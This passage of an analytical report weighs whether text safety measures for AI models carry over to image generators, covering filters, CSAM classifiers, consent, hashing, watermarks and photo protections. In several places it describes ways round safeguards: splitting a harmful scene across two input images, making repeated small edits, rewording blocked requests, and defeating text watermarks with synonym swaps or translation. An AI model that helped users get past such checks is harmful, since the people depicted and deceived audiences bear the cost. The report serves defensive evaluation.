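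where ρ sets the size of the adjustment. This needs a good classifier for each harm, and it is slow. In Park and colleagues' timings, it took 17.7 seconds per picture, compared with 7.7 for CALM and 5.5 for the unmodified model.

### Tests that would settle transfer

The steering results would be easier to interpret if researchers compared vectors at strengths that damage images equally. They could adjust the strength of a transferred vector, the generator's own vector and many random vectors until each raised the image-distance score by, say, three points, and then compare attack success rates. The test prompts should include boxing matches and ambulance crews, and people should check whether those images still match their prompts.

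To test whether the language model and the image model share a representation of harm beyond the text encoder, researchers could leave the text encoder unchanged and steer the denoising network. They would use harmless captions to fit a mapping from the language model's activations to the denoising network's activations as it draws those captions, then translate the safety vector and add it to the denoising network. If the translated vector suppressed harmful content better than random vectors that did equal damage, the denoising network would share some of the language model's representation of harm. If it failed but a vector learned in the denoising network succeeded, the transfer would stop at the text encoder.

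None of these steering studies tried to move a safeguard from pictures to text. Researchers could test transfer in both directions with a unified model by learning one vector from its written replies and another from its pictures, then trying each on both kinds of output.

Erasure needs a different test because researchers must determine whether the concept is gone. They could adapt the idea behind TOFU by training a unified model on stories and drawings of an invented character, then making it unlearn only the stories. They would ask for drawings and compare them with drawings from a model never trained on the character. They should also try to bring the character back with rephrased prompts, artificial words and an uploaded drawing. If only the uploaded drawing worked, and it worked equally well on the model never trained on the character, the unlearning would have succeeded in both text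 and pictures, and the remaining risk would come from what users supply.

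## Do filters on requests and outputs carry over?

Unlike erasure and steering, a filter doesn't change what happens inside a model, so it should be the easiest safeguard to move between text and images. A company can put its chatbot's filter in front of its image generator without retraining either. Whether this works depends on how much harm the filter still catches and how many harmless requests it blocks by mistake.

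### One request through OpenAI's checks

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague at her desk and asks ChatGPT to show her in a bikini. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 describes the checks the request would face. First, a language model compares the request with the company's policies and can refuse it before it reaches the image generator. If the request passes, a second program, called a safety reasoning model, examines the text and the photograph, separately and together, for malicious edits. OpenAI trained this program to consider the likely purpose of a request as well as its content. If it finds nothing wrong, the generator makes the picture, and the same program examines the result and can block it before the user sees it.

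### What the checks caught

The fullest figures are for the previous version, in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). Staff wrote prompts designed to produce pictures that break the company's rules. An AI grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI took the consensus as the verdict. OpenAI then worked out which rule-breaking pictures each check would have stopped. It tested a standard mode and a thinking mode, in which the system reasons and uses tools before drawing. Thinking mode produced so few rule-breaking pictures that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more.

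| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In standard mode, the prompt check flagged more than three-quarters of the harmful pictures. This is good evidence that text filtering carries over to images, at least when the harm is evident from the prompt. The image check caught another 129 pictures, nearly a fifth of the total.

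The two checks also tend to miss different pictures. Both missed 27 of the 685 pictures in standard mode and 58 of the 464 in thinking mode, not much more than the 20 or so and 56 or so expected if their mistakes were unrelated. A company that already filters requests therefore gains a lot by also filtering pictures.

Thinking mode is no less safe, even though the checks caught a smaller share of its rule-breaking pictures. In both modes, just under 0.9% of all pictures would have broken the rules and still reached the user. OpenAI trained thinking mode to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures, so fewer bad pictures reached the checks, and those that did were harder to catch.

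These results depend on OpenAI's grader. If the grader and the safety model tend to miss the same harmful pictures, those pictures count as safe. The grader also applies OpenAI's policy, which may allow pictures that other people consider harmful. This could help explain why Zhu and colleagues found that GPT Image 2 refused only about 5% of their requests for things like forged records.

The card for Images 2.5 breaks the results down by subject. The table gives the results for Sunburst, the more precise of the two models. The last column divides the number of blocked requests by the sum of blocked requests and unsafe pictures shown. This assumes that every blocked request would otherwise have produced an unsafe picture.

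| Subject | Harmless picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share of unsafe results stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99.4% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97.1% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96.3% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96.2% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95.2% |
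| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 93.8% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78.1% |

The checks let through no unsafe pictures on extremism and did well on sexual content, which is usually visible in the picture. They did worst on wrongdoing, where the harm often depends on how someone later uses the picture. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, but the percentages fit one unsafe picture shown from 193 prompts about sexual content and seven from 245 about wrongdoing. The gap between those two subjects is too wide to be chance, but the order of the subjects in between could easily change in another test.

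Neither card gives a separate result for uploaded photographs, which matter most to someone like Jane Doe, or reports how many harmless requests the checks block. OpenAI's 2025 addendum did measure wrongful refusals.

OpenAI's work on biological risks comes closest to a direct comparison of text and image filters. OpenAI asked Images 2.0 for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, and had a bioweapons expert examine the results. The expert found a limited number accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI then adapted its biology policy for images and tested its safety model on 772 images. It reports that recall (the share of harmful items the model finds) and precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) were comparable to those of its text system.

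This supports the shared-problem view, though OpenAI published neither pair of numbers. It is also an easy case for that view, because a laboratory procedure contains the same information in text or in an image. The difference between text and image is much greater when the subject is a woman being undressed.

### Filters built for text

OpenAI also offers other companies a free filter, based on its *Omni-moderation* model, that accepts both text and pictures. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories of harm that the model can flag. It can flag only six of them in pictures: sexual content, two kinds of violence and three kinds of self-harm. It can flag harassment, hate, instructions for illegal acts and sexual content involving minors only in text.

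OpenAI does not explain why it divides the categories this way. Most of the six cover things a picture can show directly, such as nudity or a wound, while harassment usually depends on who the target is. But a swastika is visible too, so this can't be the whole explanation. An image app that relied only on this filter would get no harassment warning about a picture that humiliates a named classmate, even though the filter can flag a paragraph that does the same.

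The accuracy scores cover text only and date from 2024. They summarise the filter's precision across all settings from lenient to strict, and 1 is perfect. Sexual content scored 0.950, sexual content involving minors 0.872, illegal instructions 0.747 and threatening harassment 0.637. Sexual content was the easiest category for this text filter and among the easiest for the image system. But these scores also fall when a category is rare in the test data, so the ranking may partly reflect how many examples each category had.

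Newer text filters can apply a written policy without training for each category. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company tested two such models, which reason about whether a text breaks the policy. It reports an F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Both models scored 82.9% on one public test. On another, which uses conversations with chatbots, they scored 79.3% and 79.9%. If precision and recall were both 83%, the filter would miss about one harmful text in six, and about one flag in six would be wrong. OpenAI says that an ordinary classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that reasoning through each text takes a lot of time and computing power. Text filtering is therefore still far from a finished solution that image services could simply adopt.

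### Checking the whole picture first

Filtering outputs suits images better than chat, partly because of the delay that slow checks add. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), its faster model needs at least six seconds to make even a low-quality picture. Someone already waiting that long may hardly notice another second while a reasoning model examines the picture. Chatbot users expect the first words almost at once, so holding back each reply until a filter has checked all of it would make the chatbot feel much slower.

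A finished picture also tends to contain most of the evidence of harms such as nudity or gore, whereas a single chatbot reply may contain very little evidence of harm. In the long conversations that Moore and colleagues studied, each affectionate or flattering message could look harmless, but the danger came from months of such messages.

An image service can also replace a harmful picture instead of blocking it, because the user has not seen anything yet. *A Safety Report*, a January 2026 assessment of seven models, found that Google's Nano Banana Pro quietly changes risky prompts to produce milder pictures. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 either blocks a request or lets it through, and the pictures that get past its filters tend to be highly toxic or disturbing. On a public set of safety tests, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream's. Both models did badly on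 violence.

Those rates can't be used to rank Google against OpenAI, whose 99% looks much better, because the prompts and graders were different. Refusal counts can't be used either, because they would miss the risky requests that Google's model turns into milder pictures. Google's approach resembles OpenAI's thinking mode, and a chatbot can do something similar by answering the safe part of a question.

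### What a picture does not show

In the earlier example of the colleague at her desk, if the first checks fail, the final picture is of a woman in a bikini beside a pool. Nothing in the picture shows whether she asked for it or a stranger made it to humiliate her.

The change from the uploaded photograph is more informative. The upload shows the woman in a blouse and the result does not, so a filter that compares them can detect that the user undressed her, but not whether she agreed. The company must then either block all such edits, including those by a swimwear shop or by a woman choosing a bikini for herself, or allow some abuse. Sometimes the request reveals the lack of consent, as when Reuters reporters told Grok that the person in the photograph had not consented, but most abusers have no reason to disclose this.

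Filters also can't detect whether an event really happened. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, requested 20 compromising pictures of election candidates and got 16 of them. OpenAI reports unsafe pictures for only 0.35% of its political prompts, but it used a wider range of prompts and counted violations of its own policy, while NewsGuard counted the requests that produced the picture it wanted. A picture of a candidate asleep in parliament could therefore count as a success in NewsGuard's test without violating OpenAI's policy.

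Twenty requests are also too few for a precise rate. Even if NewsGuard had drawn them at random from all such requests, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 58% to 92%. But the test does show a limit of filters that would remain with a larger sample. Nothing in a photorealistic picture of a candidate taking an envelope of cash shows that the meeting never took place. A filter can block realistic pictures of candidates in embarrassing situations, which would also block some satire, or it can search for reports of the event. A text filter has the same difficulty with the sentence "She took the bribe on Tuesday."

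Appearance only partly reveals age, because a 16-year-old and an adult can look the same age. If a program's estimates were often wrong by three years, it would have to treat everyone who looks younger than about 20 as a possible child to catch most 17-year-olds, and it would then flag many adults. A generated person has no real age, so the filter can only judge how old the person looks. Age is often easier to identify in text, because a story may state that a character is 15.

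Harmless pictures can be combined into a harmful one. GPT-5 produced more harmful pictures when Lee and colleagues split a harmful scene across two innocent-looking input pictures. Checking the output helps if the combination is visibly harmful, such as a knife from one photograph held to a throat from the other. It helps less if someone combines a married politician's portrait with a picture of a hotel bedroom, because the result shows nothing violent or explicit and the harm comes from what viewers will conclude about the politician.

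Repeated edits cause a similar problem. A user could ask for a slightly shorter skirt four times, and each picture would differ only a little from the last. A filter could catch this by comparing every result with the original upload. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to reread the whole conversation, but many conversations lack a fixed starting point like the original photograph.

### Detecting child sexual abuse material

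Consent makes no difference to whether an image is child sexual abuse material, so a filter does not have to determine consent, which is not visible in an image. It still has to estimate age, and it has to recognise new images, which matching against known images cannot do.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for this purpose. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* explains that it examines the picture itself and produces risk scores, which human reviewers use to decide what to look at first. A separate signal indicates whether the material may be AI-generated. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier.

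OpenAI tested the classifier on pictures that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new tool would flag 48% fewer images than its existing one while finding about the same number of abusive images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Flagged images would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse. This is a large gain for the people who review them, but it is relative to the old tool. If 20% of the old tool's flags were correct, for example, about 38% of the new tool's would be. Because the test used uploads, it does not show how well the classifier works on new pictures from OpenAI's own generator.

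Three companies tried the classifier before its release, and each measured something different. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. Precision would probably be worse at lower scores, and the figure doesn't measure how many abusive images the classifier missed. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, but that rate depends on the company's rules as well as the classifier's accuracy. SafetyKit measured recall only for drawings and animations, and found that the classifier detected 90% of cases that sexualised children.

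A false alarm can affect a user's account as well as a picture. OpenAI warns ChatGPT users who seem to be looking for abuse material, deletes the conversation and suspends their access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to a closed account and a report to the authorities. Human review is therefore very important. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that an organisation can use the classifier only if it has a way to review flagged images and report them. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home has no such process and can leave out the filter.

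OpenAI (2026) published a model card with the classifier, which covers its training data, performance across demographic groups and known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcome this as a rare step in a field where platforms have relied on a few opaque tools. An earlier Tech Policy Press article, *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images. It found even fewer tools for detecting grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust to abuse them, often through written messages. For child safety, companies have more ready-made filters for pictures than for conversations.

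### Small error rates at three billion pictures a week

None of these tests shows how a filter would perform on ordinary traffic, where abusive requests are rare. In September, OpenAI reported 3 billion pictures a week. If one request in 100,000 were an attempt to undress someone, there would be 30,000 abusive requests a week, and a filter that stopped 99% of them would still let 300 through. If it also wrongly blocked 0.1% of harmless requests, it would stop about 3 million harmless pictures a week.

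Only about one block in 100 would then be correct, even though the filter is rarely wrong about a request, because harmless requests outnumber abusive ones by almost 100,000 to one. At the 4 billion pictures a week that OpenAI reported in November, the same rates would let 400 abusive requests through and block about 4 million harmless ones each week.

The figure of 300 also depends on everyone giving up after one attempt. If each abuser rewords the request and tries up to five times, with a 1% chance of success each time, about 1,470 of the 30,000 will succeed. Suspending accounts after repeated blocks would lower that number, but with so many mistaken blocks, it would also punish innocent users who try again.

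A narrower filter could block far fewer harmless pictures. Suppose that one request in 1,000 asks to change the clothing of a person in an uploaded photograph, and that these 3 million requests include all 30,000 abusive ones. If the company applied the filter only to these requests, with the same 0.1% error rate, it would block about 3,000 harmless pictures instead of 3 million. Banning every such edit would stop nearly all of the abuse, along with 2.97 million harmless pictures, slightly fewer than the general filter blocks.

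These numbers are invented, except for the weekly totals, and a real system would sometimes miss a clothing edit. The example still shows why a company should first find the small group of requests where abuse is concentrated. That group is easier to find for undressing, which usually requires an uploaded photograph and an instruction about clothes, than for a chatbot user's growing delusion, which may have no obvious starting point.

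### Measuring how well a filter transfers

OpenAI could partly answer the question from its own records by publishing the precision and recall of its biology filters for text and images. It could then publish the same figures for violence, self-harm and sexual content, along with the share of harmless requests that each filter blocks.

Independent researchers could test this by training two copies of one model that accepts both text and pictures. Copy A would learn from harmful and harmless texts, and copy B from pictures with matching content. For example, if A's training included a paragraph of dangerous medical advice, B's would include a picture of a leaflet that gives the same advice. The researchers would adjust both copies until each blocked 0.1% of harmless pictures, then compare how many harmful pictures they caught. If B caught 90% and A caught 80%, most of the filter's ability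 would have carried over from text. They could also add pictures to A's training until it matched B, to learn how many fewer labelled pictures a company needs if it starts with a text filter.

The set of harmless pictures would have to be large. If a filter wrongly blocked 0.1% of them, a set of 100,000 would produce only about 100 errors, just enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Many of the pictures should come from ordinary use, and others, such as accurate medical leaflets, should resemble the harmful ones.

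Uploaded photographs need a separate test. Volunteers could supply pictures of themselves in hats, and removing the hat could stand in for undressing. The researchers would train copy A as a text filter on written requests to remove hats, then have users try to remove them with one plain instruction, with four small edits, or by combining two photographs. If A blocked the plain instruction but missed the small edits and the combined photographs, the text filter would have carried over only for users who state their goal explicitly.

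## Safeguards that depend on the user or on the person depicted

A filter only has to recognise harmful content, so the same filter can often check both text and pictures. Other safeguards work only if a particular person takes part. A helpline protects the user who calls it, and a woman can refuse the use of her face only if someone asks her. A company could easily copy a safeguard that depends on the user from its chatbot to its image generator and still do nothing to protect the people in the pictures.

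| Measure | Who has to act | Whom it mainly protects | Counterpart in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis referrals and break reminders | The company and the user | The user | The same measure |
| Parental controls and age checks | The company and, for controls, a parent | Young users | The same measure |
| Warnings to would-be offenders | The company and the user | Children | The same measure |
| Consent to use a likeness | The company and the person depicted | The person depicted | Weak, because many people can share a name |
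| Matching of known images | Whoever reports the picture, and the platforms | People in pictures already found | Works only for close copies |
| Records of origin and watermarks | The company, the platforms and the viewer | Deceived audiences | Exists, but editing removes it more easily |
| Protective changes to photographs | Whoever posts the photograph | The person depicted | No close equivalent |

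### Help for the user

In October 2025 OpenAI described how ChatGPT passes sensitive conversations to a version of GPT-5 updated with advice from mental health experts. The model tries to calm the user and point them to crisis services. OpenAI's tests with simulated conversations about self-harm are good evidence that the chatbot responds more safely than before, but they don't show how many people call a helpline or whether those who call are safer afterwards.

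eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* mentions a California law that requires chatbots to remind users every three hours that they are talking to an AI. Few teenagers use ChatGPT for that long without a break, so a reminder timed to unbroken use would reach hardly any of them. The few it reached may need it most, but they may also be the most used to dismissing it.

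Protections for teenagers depend on knowing which users are teenagers. OpenAI's age check misclassified about 12% of minors as adults during testing, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI's Adult Mode Hits Second Delay Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Those minors would get the adult version of the service. A stricter check would identify more minors but would also misclassify more adults.

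These measures can work as well in an image service as in a chatbot. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a picture of self-harm can get the same helpline number as someone who writes about it. But if a 15-year-old boy uploads a classmate's photograph and asks for a nude, a break reminder only delays him by a few seconds, and a helpline number doesn't help the girl. An alert to his parents might help her if it covers such requests and the parents act on it, but parental alerts don't apply if the user is her adult ex-boyfriend.

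The same is true of text. James Florence's chatbots gave strangers a professor's home address, and offering Florence a break or a helpline would not have protected her. These measures are limited when the victim is someone other than the user, whether the model produces images or text.

An age check can help the person depicted if it examines the picture instead of the user. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes such a check for its video generator. When a classifier detected a possible minor in an uploaded image, the system applied stricter limits to any video made from it. This check works like a filter and doesn't need the user to cooperate.

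### Warnings to people who may offend

Warnings about child sexual abuse material are a partial exception, because they address the user to protect someone else. Business Standard reports that the warnings OpenAI added to ChatGPT in November 2026 explain the harm of sexualising children, including in AI-generated material, and direct users to specialist services that help people change such behaviour. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI wrote them with the charity Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the organisation Protect Children and Joel Scanlan, a researcher at the University of Tasmania.

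Warning users works only if some of them are undecided. A person who is ashamed of what he has just typed, or who hadn't thought of a generated picture as harmful, may stop or seek help. A committed offender can close the warning and use another tool. The warning works equally well for story and picture requests, since both begin with a message to the chatbot.

A similar message could ask a user who wants to change the clothes in a photograph whether the person pictured agreed. It might stop a teenager who sees the edit as a joke, but not someone who wants to humiliate the person pictured.

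### Consent to use a likeness

When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in September 2025, it blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in. Users opted in by recording their appearance and voice as a "cameo", which OpenAI later renamed a "character". According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), these users decided who could use their character and could withdraw permission at any time. They could see, delete or report any video that included it, even drafts that other people had not shared. They could also turn on stricter rules against embarrassing scenes or major changes to their appearance.

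The right to see drafts is the most unusual of these. Most victims learn of a fake only after it has spread, if at all, whereas a Sora user could find a fake of themselves before its maker posted it. But withdrawing permission could not remove copies already downloaded.

Performers and their agents still objected to how the product treated likenesses. MPR News (2025) quotes United Talent Agency, which represents actors, calling for "controls, protections, and rightful compensation". For actors, consent is also a financial matter, because they earn a living from their faces and may want to license them, whereas a student whose classmate makes a fake of her usually just wants it not to exist.

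By March 2026 Sora also allowed users to make videos from photographs of family and friends. The uploader had to declare that everyone in the photograph had consented. The declaration is the weak point in the design because it comes from the person with a reason to lie. The people in the photograph might have no Sora account, and therefore no list of drafts to check. OpenAI applied stricter content rules to these videos than to characters. Those rules would limit the damage from a false declaration but would not reveal that it was false.

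In OpenAI's launch tests, which used prompts written to provoke violations, the safeguards blocked 98.4% of unsafe sexual content that used a person's likeness and 96.0% of unsafe sexual content that did not. They let through 97.6% and 96.2%, respectively, of the harmless content. The tests came before OpenAI allowed uploads based on a declaration. They also measured whether a video was sexual, not whether the person in it had agreed, so a video of a fully clothed woman confessing to theft could pass without her consent.

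OpenAI closed the Sora app on April 26, 2026, and planned to close the interface for other companies' software on September 24, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The design is still a useful model because it shows that a company can ask the person depicted directly when that person is also a user. For everyone else, an image service could refuse to animate or undress a recognisable person until that person confirms, for example by taking a live photograph. That would protect Jane Doe better than a tick-box, but the company would have to collect and compare many people's faces.

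Text has no good equivalent, because thousands of people may share a name, and a story can identify a classmate through her school and hair colour without naming her. Requiring consent before writing about anyone would also stop people from writing biographies, news articles and complaints about their landlords.

### Matching copies of a known picture

Once an abusive picture exists, the person in it needs platforms to find every copy. They can do this without keeping the picture itself, by reducing it to a short code called a hash. A simple method shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares and writes 1 for each square lighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. The result is a string of 64 digits. A platform computes the same string for each upload and counts the positions where the two differ:

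distance = number of positions where code A and code B differ

Saving the picture at lower quality might change two or three digits, while two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32. A platform might therefore treat two pictures as a match if they differ in six digits or fewer. Systems in practical use are more elaborate, but they also depend on recognising a picture despite small changes.

OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, lists several such tools, including Meta's PDQ for pictures and YouTube's CSAI Match for videos. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children supplies lists of codes for known abuse material, including one for AI-generated material. The Internet Watch Foundation offers a matching service for small companies that lack the staff to build their own. OpenAI checks for material that its child-safety team has flagged or that appears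 in a library vetted by Thorn, a child-safety organisation.

Matching greatly helps the person depicted because one report can get a picture removed from many places. A victim's own device can compute the code used for matching, so she doesn't have to send the picture to anyone. But somebody has to find the picture first, and it can still be posted on any platform that doesn't use the list of codes.

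Matching also cannot recognise a new picture. If a platform blocks a fake of Maddie, the person who made it can generate another in seconds, with a different pose and a different code. Companies therefore also use classifiers such as OpenAI's. Matching protects people best when the harm comes from one picture that spreads widely.

Text matching works on passages that people copy and paste, so a false accusation posted word for word on 50 sites is easy to trace. If a chatbot rephrases the accusation 50 times, the versions share few words, and any matching loose enough to catch them would also catch posts that deny or report the accusation.

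### Records of origin and watermarks

AI companies label their pictures in two main ways. One is a C2PA record, a note attached to the file that states where the picture came from and carries a digital signature that reveals tampering. The record can hold a lot of detail, but software often strips such data by accident, and anyone can remove it on purpose (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025, *SynthID-Image*).

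An invisible watermark is part of the picture itself. Google's SynthID uses one neural network to add a faint pattern to a finished picture and another to detect it. The pattern can also carry a message in bits (ones and zeros). Gowal and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off: strengthening the pattern so it survives more editing, or lengthening its message, makes it harder to hide. They write that perfect security is impossible, so they aim to make attacks require substantial resources. They also consider forgery, in which someone adds a watermark to a real photograph to make it seem fake.

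Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos by October 2026, when it opened its detector to the public, according to *Google rolls out public AI detection tool as watermarking race heats up* (2026). The detector also reads marks on content from OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao and Apple. xAI is not on that list, so the detector may find nothing in a picture made by Grok.

Text watermarks work by influencing a model's choice of words. Anna Desmarais, in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules*, describes textGrain, which OpenAI introduced in October 2026. After "today the weather is", the words "warm" and "cool" might be almost equally likely. A secret key and the preceding tokens determine which one the watermark makes more likely. A single word choice can't show that a text is watermarked, but a detector with the key can check whether hundreds of choices match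 the favoured words more often than chance would predict.

A picture has far more room for a watermark than a text reply does. Even a small picture contains hundreds of thousands of colour values, most of which can change slightly without anyone noticing. A 200-token reply offers at most 200 choices of token, and often only one token fits. *PREEMPT* (Tang and Bharati, 2026) tested image watermarks, including one that carried 64 bits and another that carried 100. At OpenAI's rate of 4 billion pictures a week, 64 bits are enough to give every picture its own number for tens of millions of years.

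OpenAI's text detector, by contrast, has trouble reliably telling whether a passage is watermarked. It found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages, with a target of one false alarm per 100 unmarked passages. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* explains that detection works less well on recipes and mathematics because they allow less choice of words. Anthropic's mark for Claude carries no information about the customer or the conversation, according to InfoQ (2026). Leaving this information out protects privacy, so its absence isn't evidence of a technical limit.

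Editing widens the difference. When OpenAI replaced 10% of the words in 400-token passages with synonyms, detection fell from 92% to 66%. When it replaced up to 25%, detection fell to 17%. The drop is steep because each choice depends on the tokens before it, so one changed word disturbs several choices. Suppose, for illustration, that each choice depends on the previous four tokens. If someone replaces a share q of the tokens at random, the share of choices left undisturbed is

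(1 − q)⁵

This is 59% when q is 10% and 24% when q is 25%. Translating the text removes the mark altogether, and detection rates are only 42% to 69% even for unedited text in other European languages, according to Lupa.cz's *Nevymahatelné nařízení EU*, a Czech article on the same tests.

Image watermarks are sturdier, and the best of them survive changes much larger than swapping in a few synonyms, but their durability varies with the watermark and the type of edit. Tang and Bharati measured the share of bits a detector read correctly after ordinary processing; guessing would get half right. TrustMark and WAM averaged over 99%. Robust-Wide and VINE survived compression and blurring but fell to about 50% after cropping or flipping. Yet Robust-Wide kept 97% of its bits on average in a harder test, in which an AI model edited the picture.

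### What a label can repair

A label that identifies a picture as AI-generated changes what people believe about it. If a voter sees a picture of a candidate taking an envelope of cash and then learns that a generator made it, the voter loses the main reason to think worse of the candidate. But the label has to reach the voter. Someone must suspect the picture before checking it with a detector, and a missing watermark doesn't prove that a picture is real.

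A mark clearly identifying the bikini picture as fake might have spared Jane Doe the fear that viewers would think she had taken it herself. It would not have stopped them from looking at a sexualised picture of her, and viewers would learn nothing new from such a mark on forums that already advertise their pictures as fakes.

Marks can also help such a victim by showing where a picture came from. Many Sora videos displayed the name of the account that made them, and OpenAI kept search tools that could trace a video back to Sora. This can help a woman prove who targeted her, but only after the harm has happened and only if the picture came from a service that marks its output.

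With text, a label can instead make a person's own writing look machine-generated. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Claude's mark may appear in writing that a person composed and Claude only proofread or translated. If a harassment victim used Claude to proofread her complaint, others could then claim that a machine had invented it.

### Protective changes to photographs

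People can also alter their photographs before posting them, so that an editing model fails on them. The change is a faint pattern, and a limit ε keeps it hard to see:

protected photograph = photograph + pattern, with no colour value changed by more than ε

Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a change of at most 4 is barely noticeable. A program adjusts the pattern over many steps to disrupt a particular editing model as much as possible.

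Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, attack the way current editors copy a face. While such an editor draws a new picture, it keeps looking back at the photograph, giving each part a weight, called attention, according to how useful it is at that moment. To draw an eye, it gives most weight to the eye in the photograph. VETO tries to spread the weights a₁, a₂, … evenly, by increasing their entropy:

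H = −(a₁ log a₁ + a₂ log a₂ + …)

With four parts, the entropy H is 0 if one part has all the weight and about 1.39 if each has a quarter. When entropy is high, the editor receives a mix of information from the whole photograph, even if the edit requires only information about an eye.

The researchers tested VETO on 300 editing tasks, a third of them defamatory and a third violent, using pictures of invented people. The open editor FLUX.2 succeeded at 81% of the tasks without protection and 3.3% with VETO at a limit of 4. A second editor, FIBO-Edit, fell from 58% to 10%, but needed a limit of 12. An AI model judged success, and people also rated VETO above three earlier methods. The protection still worked on several altered versions of FLUX.2, which matters because abusers often run such versions.

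In one example, the attacker combined a protected photograph of a professor with an unprotected photograph of another person to fake a romantic scene in a nightclub. Protecting the professor's photograph was enough to spoil the fake image.

These results are for unprocessed files, but social media platforms compress and resize uploads. Grebe and colleagues made a version of VETO whose pattern was trained to survive such changes. Edits succeeded at 3% of the unprotected rate on unprocessed files, but at 55% of it after compression and resizing. If the unprotected rate is 81%, about 45 in 100 edits would still succeed, which offers little protection against an abuser who can try more than once.

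Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, found similar problems in eight other methods, tested on 100 portraits. They compressed each protected portrait, halved its size and gave it to a model that edits faces or makes them talk. They then compared the result with one made from the unprotected portrait, on a scale where 1 means identical. For DF-RAP, compression and resizing raised the similarity from 0.51 to 0.88, removing most of the protection, even though its designers had prepared it for compression by social networks. For FaceLock, similarity rose only from 0.52 to 0.60. Sun and colleagues warn of a "false sense of security", which seems right for most of the methods but too harsh for FaceLock on this measure.

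Tang and Bharati concluded, more hopefully, that routine processing alone seldom defeats protection. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because their tests differed. For this test, Tang and Bharati appear to have compared the processed photograph with the original, without then having an AI model edit it. They also applied compression and resizing separately. Sun and colleagues applied them in sequence and checked the AI-edited result, which is closer to what happens to a photograph on X.

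Stronger patterns last longer but are easier to see. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) reports the same trade-off for a related defence meant to stop someone from training a model on several pictures of one person. A user might accept slight graininess in a profile picture, but probably not in wedding photographs.

This leaves the work to the potential victim, who has to protect every photograph of herself before anyone posts it, including those her friends take. An abuser needs only one that she missed. Computing VETO's pattern also requires the editor's weights, which the public doesn't have for Grok. No equivalent exists for text, because someone who wants a chatbot to write lies about her needs only her name, and she can't distort that without becoming unrecognisable to everyone else.

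### The outcomes to measure

Companies could fill some of the gaps from their own records. OpenAI could publish how many users open a crisis service's page after a referral, and how many warned users ask for abuse material again once their 24-hour suspension ends. Its count of reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children can't be used to work out how many ask again, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one picture. To test whether the warning's wording matters, OpenAI could randomly assign users one of two versions while blocking all of their requests. It still couldn't track users who moved to another service.

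The useful measure of a likeness-consent safeguard is how often declarations of consent are false. A service could estimate this by asking a random sample of uploaders to have the person in the photograph confirm their consent. To measure how well image matching works, platforms could report how long copies of a picture stay online after the first report and how often a new fake of the same person replaces a blocked one.

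Protective changes to photographs need testing outside the laboratory. Volunteers could post protected and unprotected photographs of themselves on several platforms, and researchers could download them and use current image-editing models to add a hat. If the hat appeared as often in both sets, the protection would have failed without anyone trying to remove it. Even a good result would not show whether women who protect their photographs appear in fewer fakes, or whether abusers just use an older, unprotected photograph or target someone else.

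## What changes when anyone can download the model

Researchers need an editing model's weights to compute protective patterns for photographs. But once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without its filters, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Two releases in 2022

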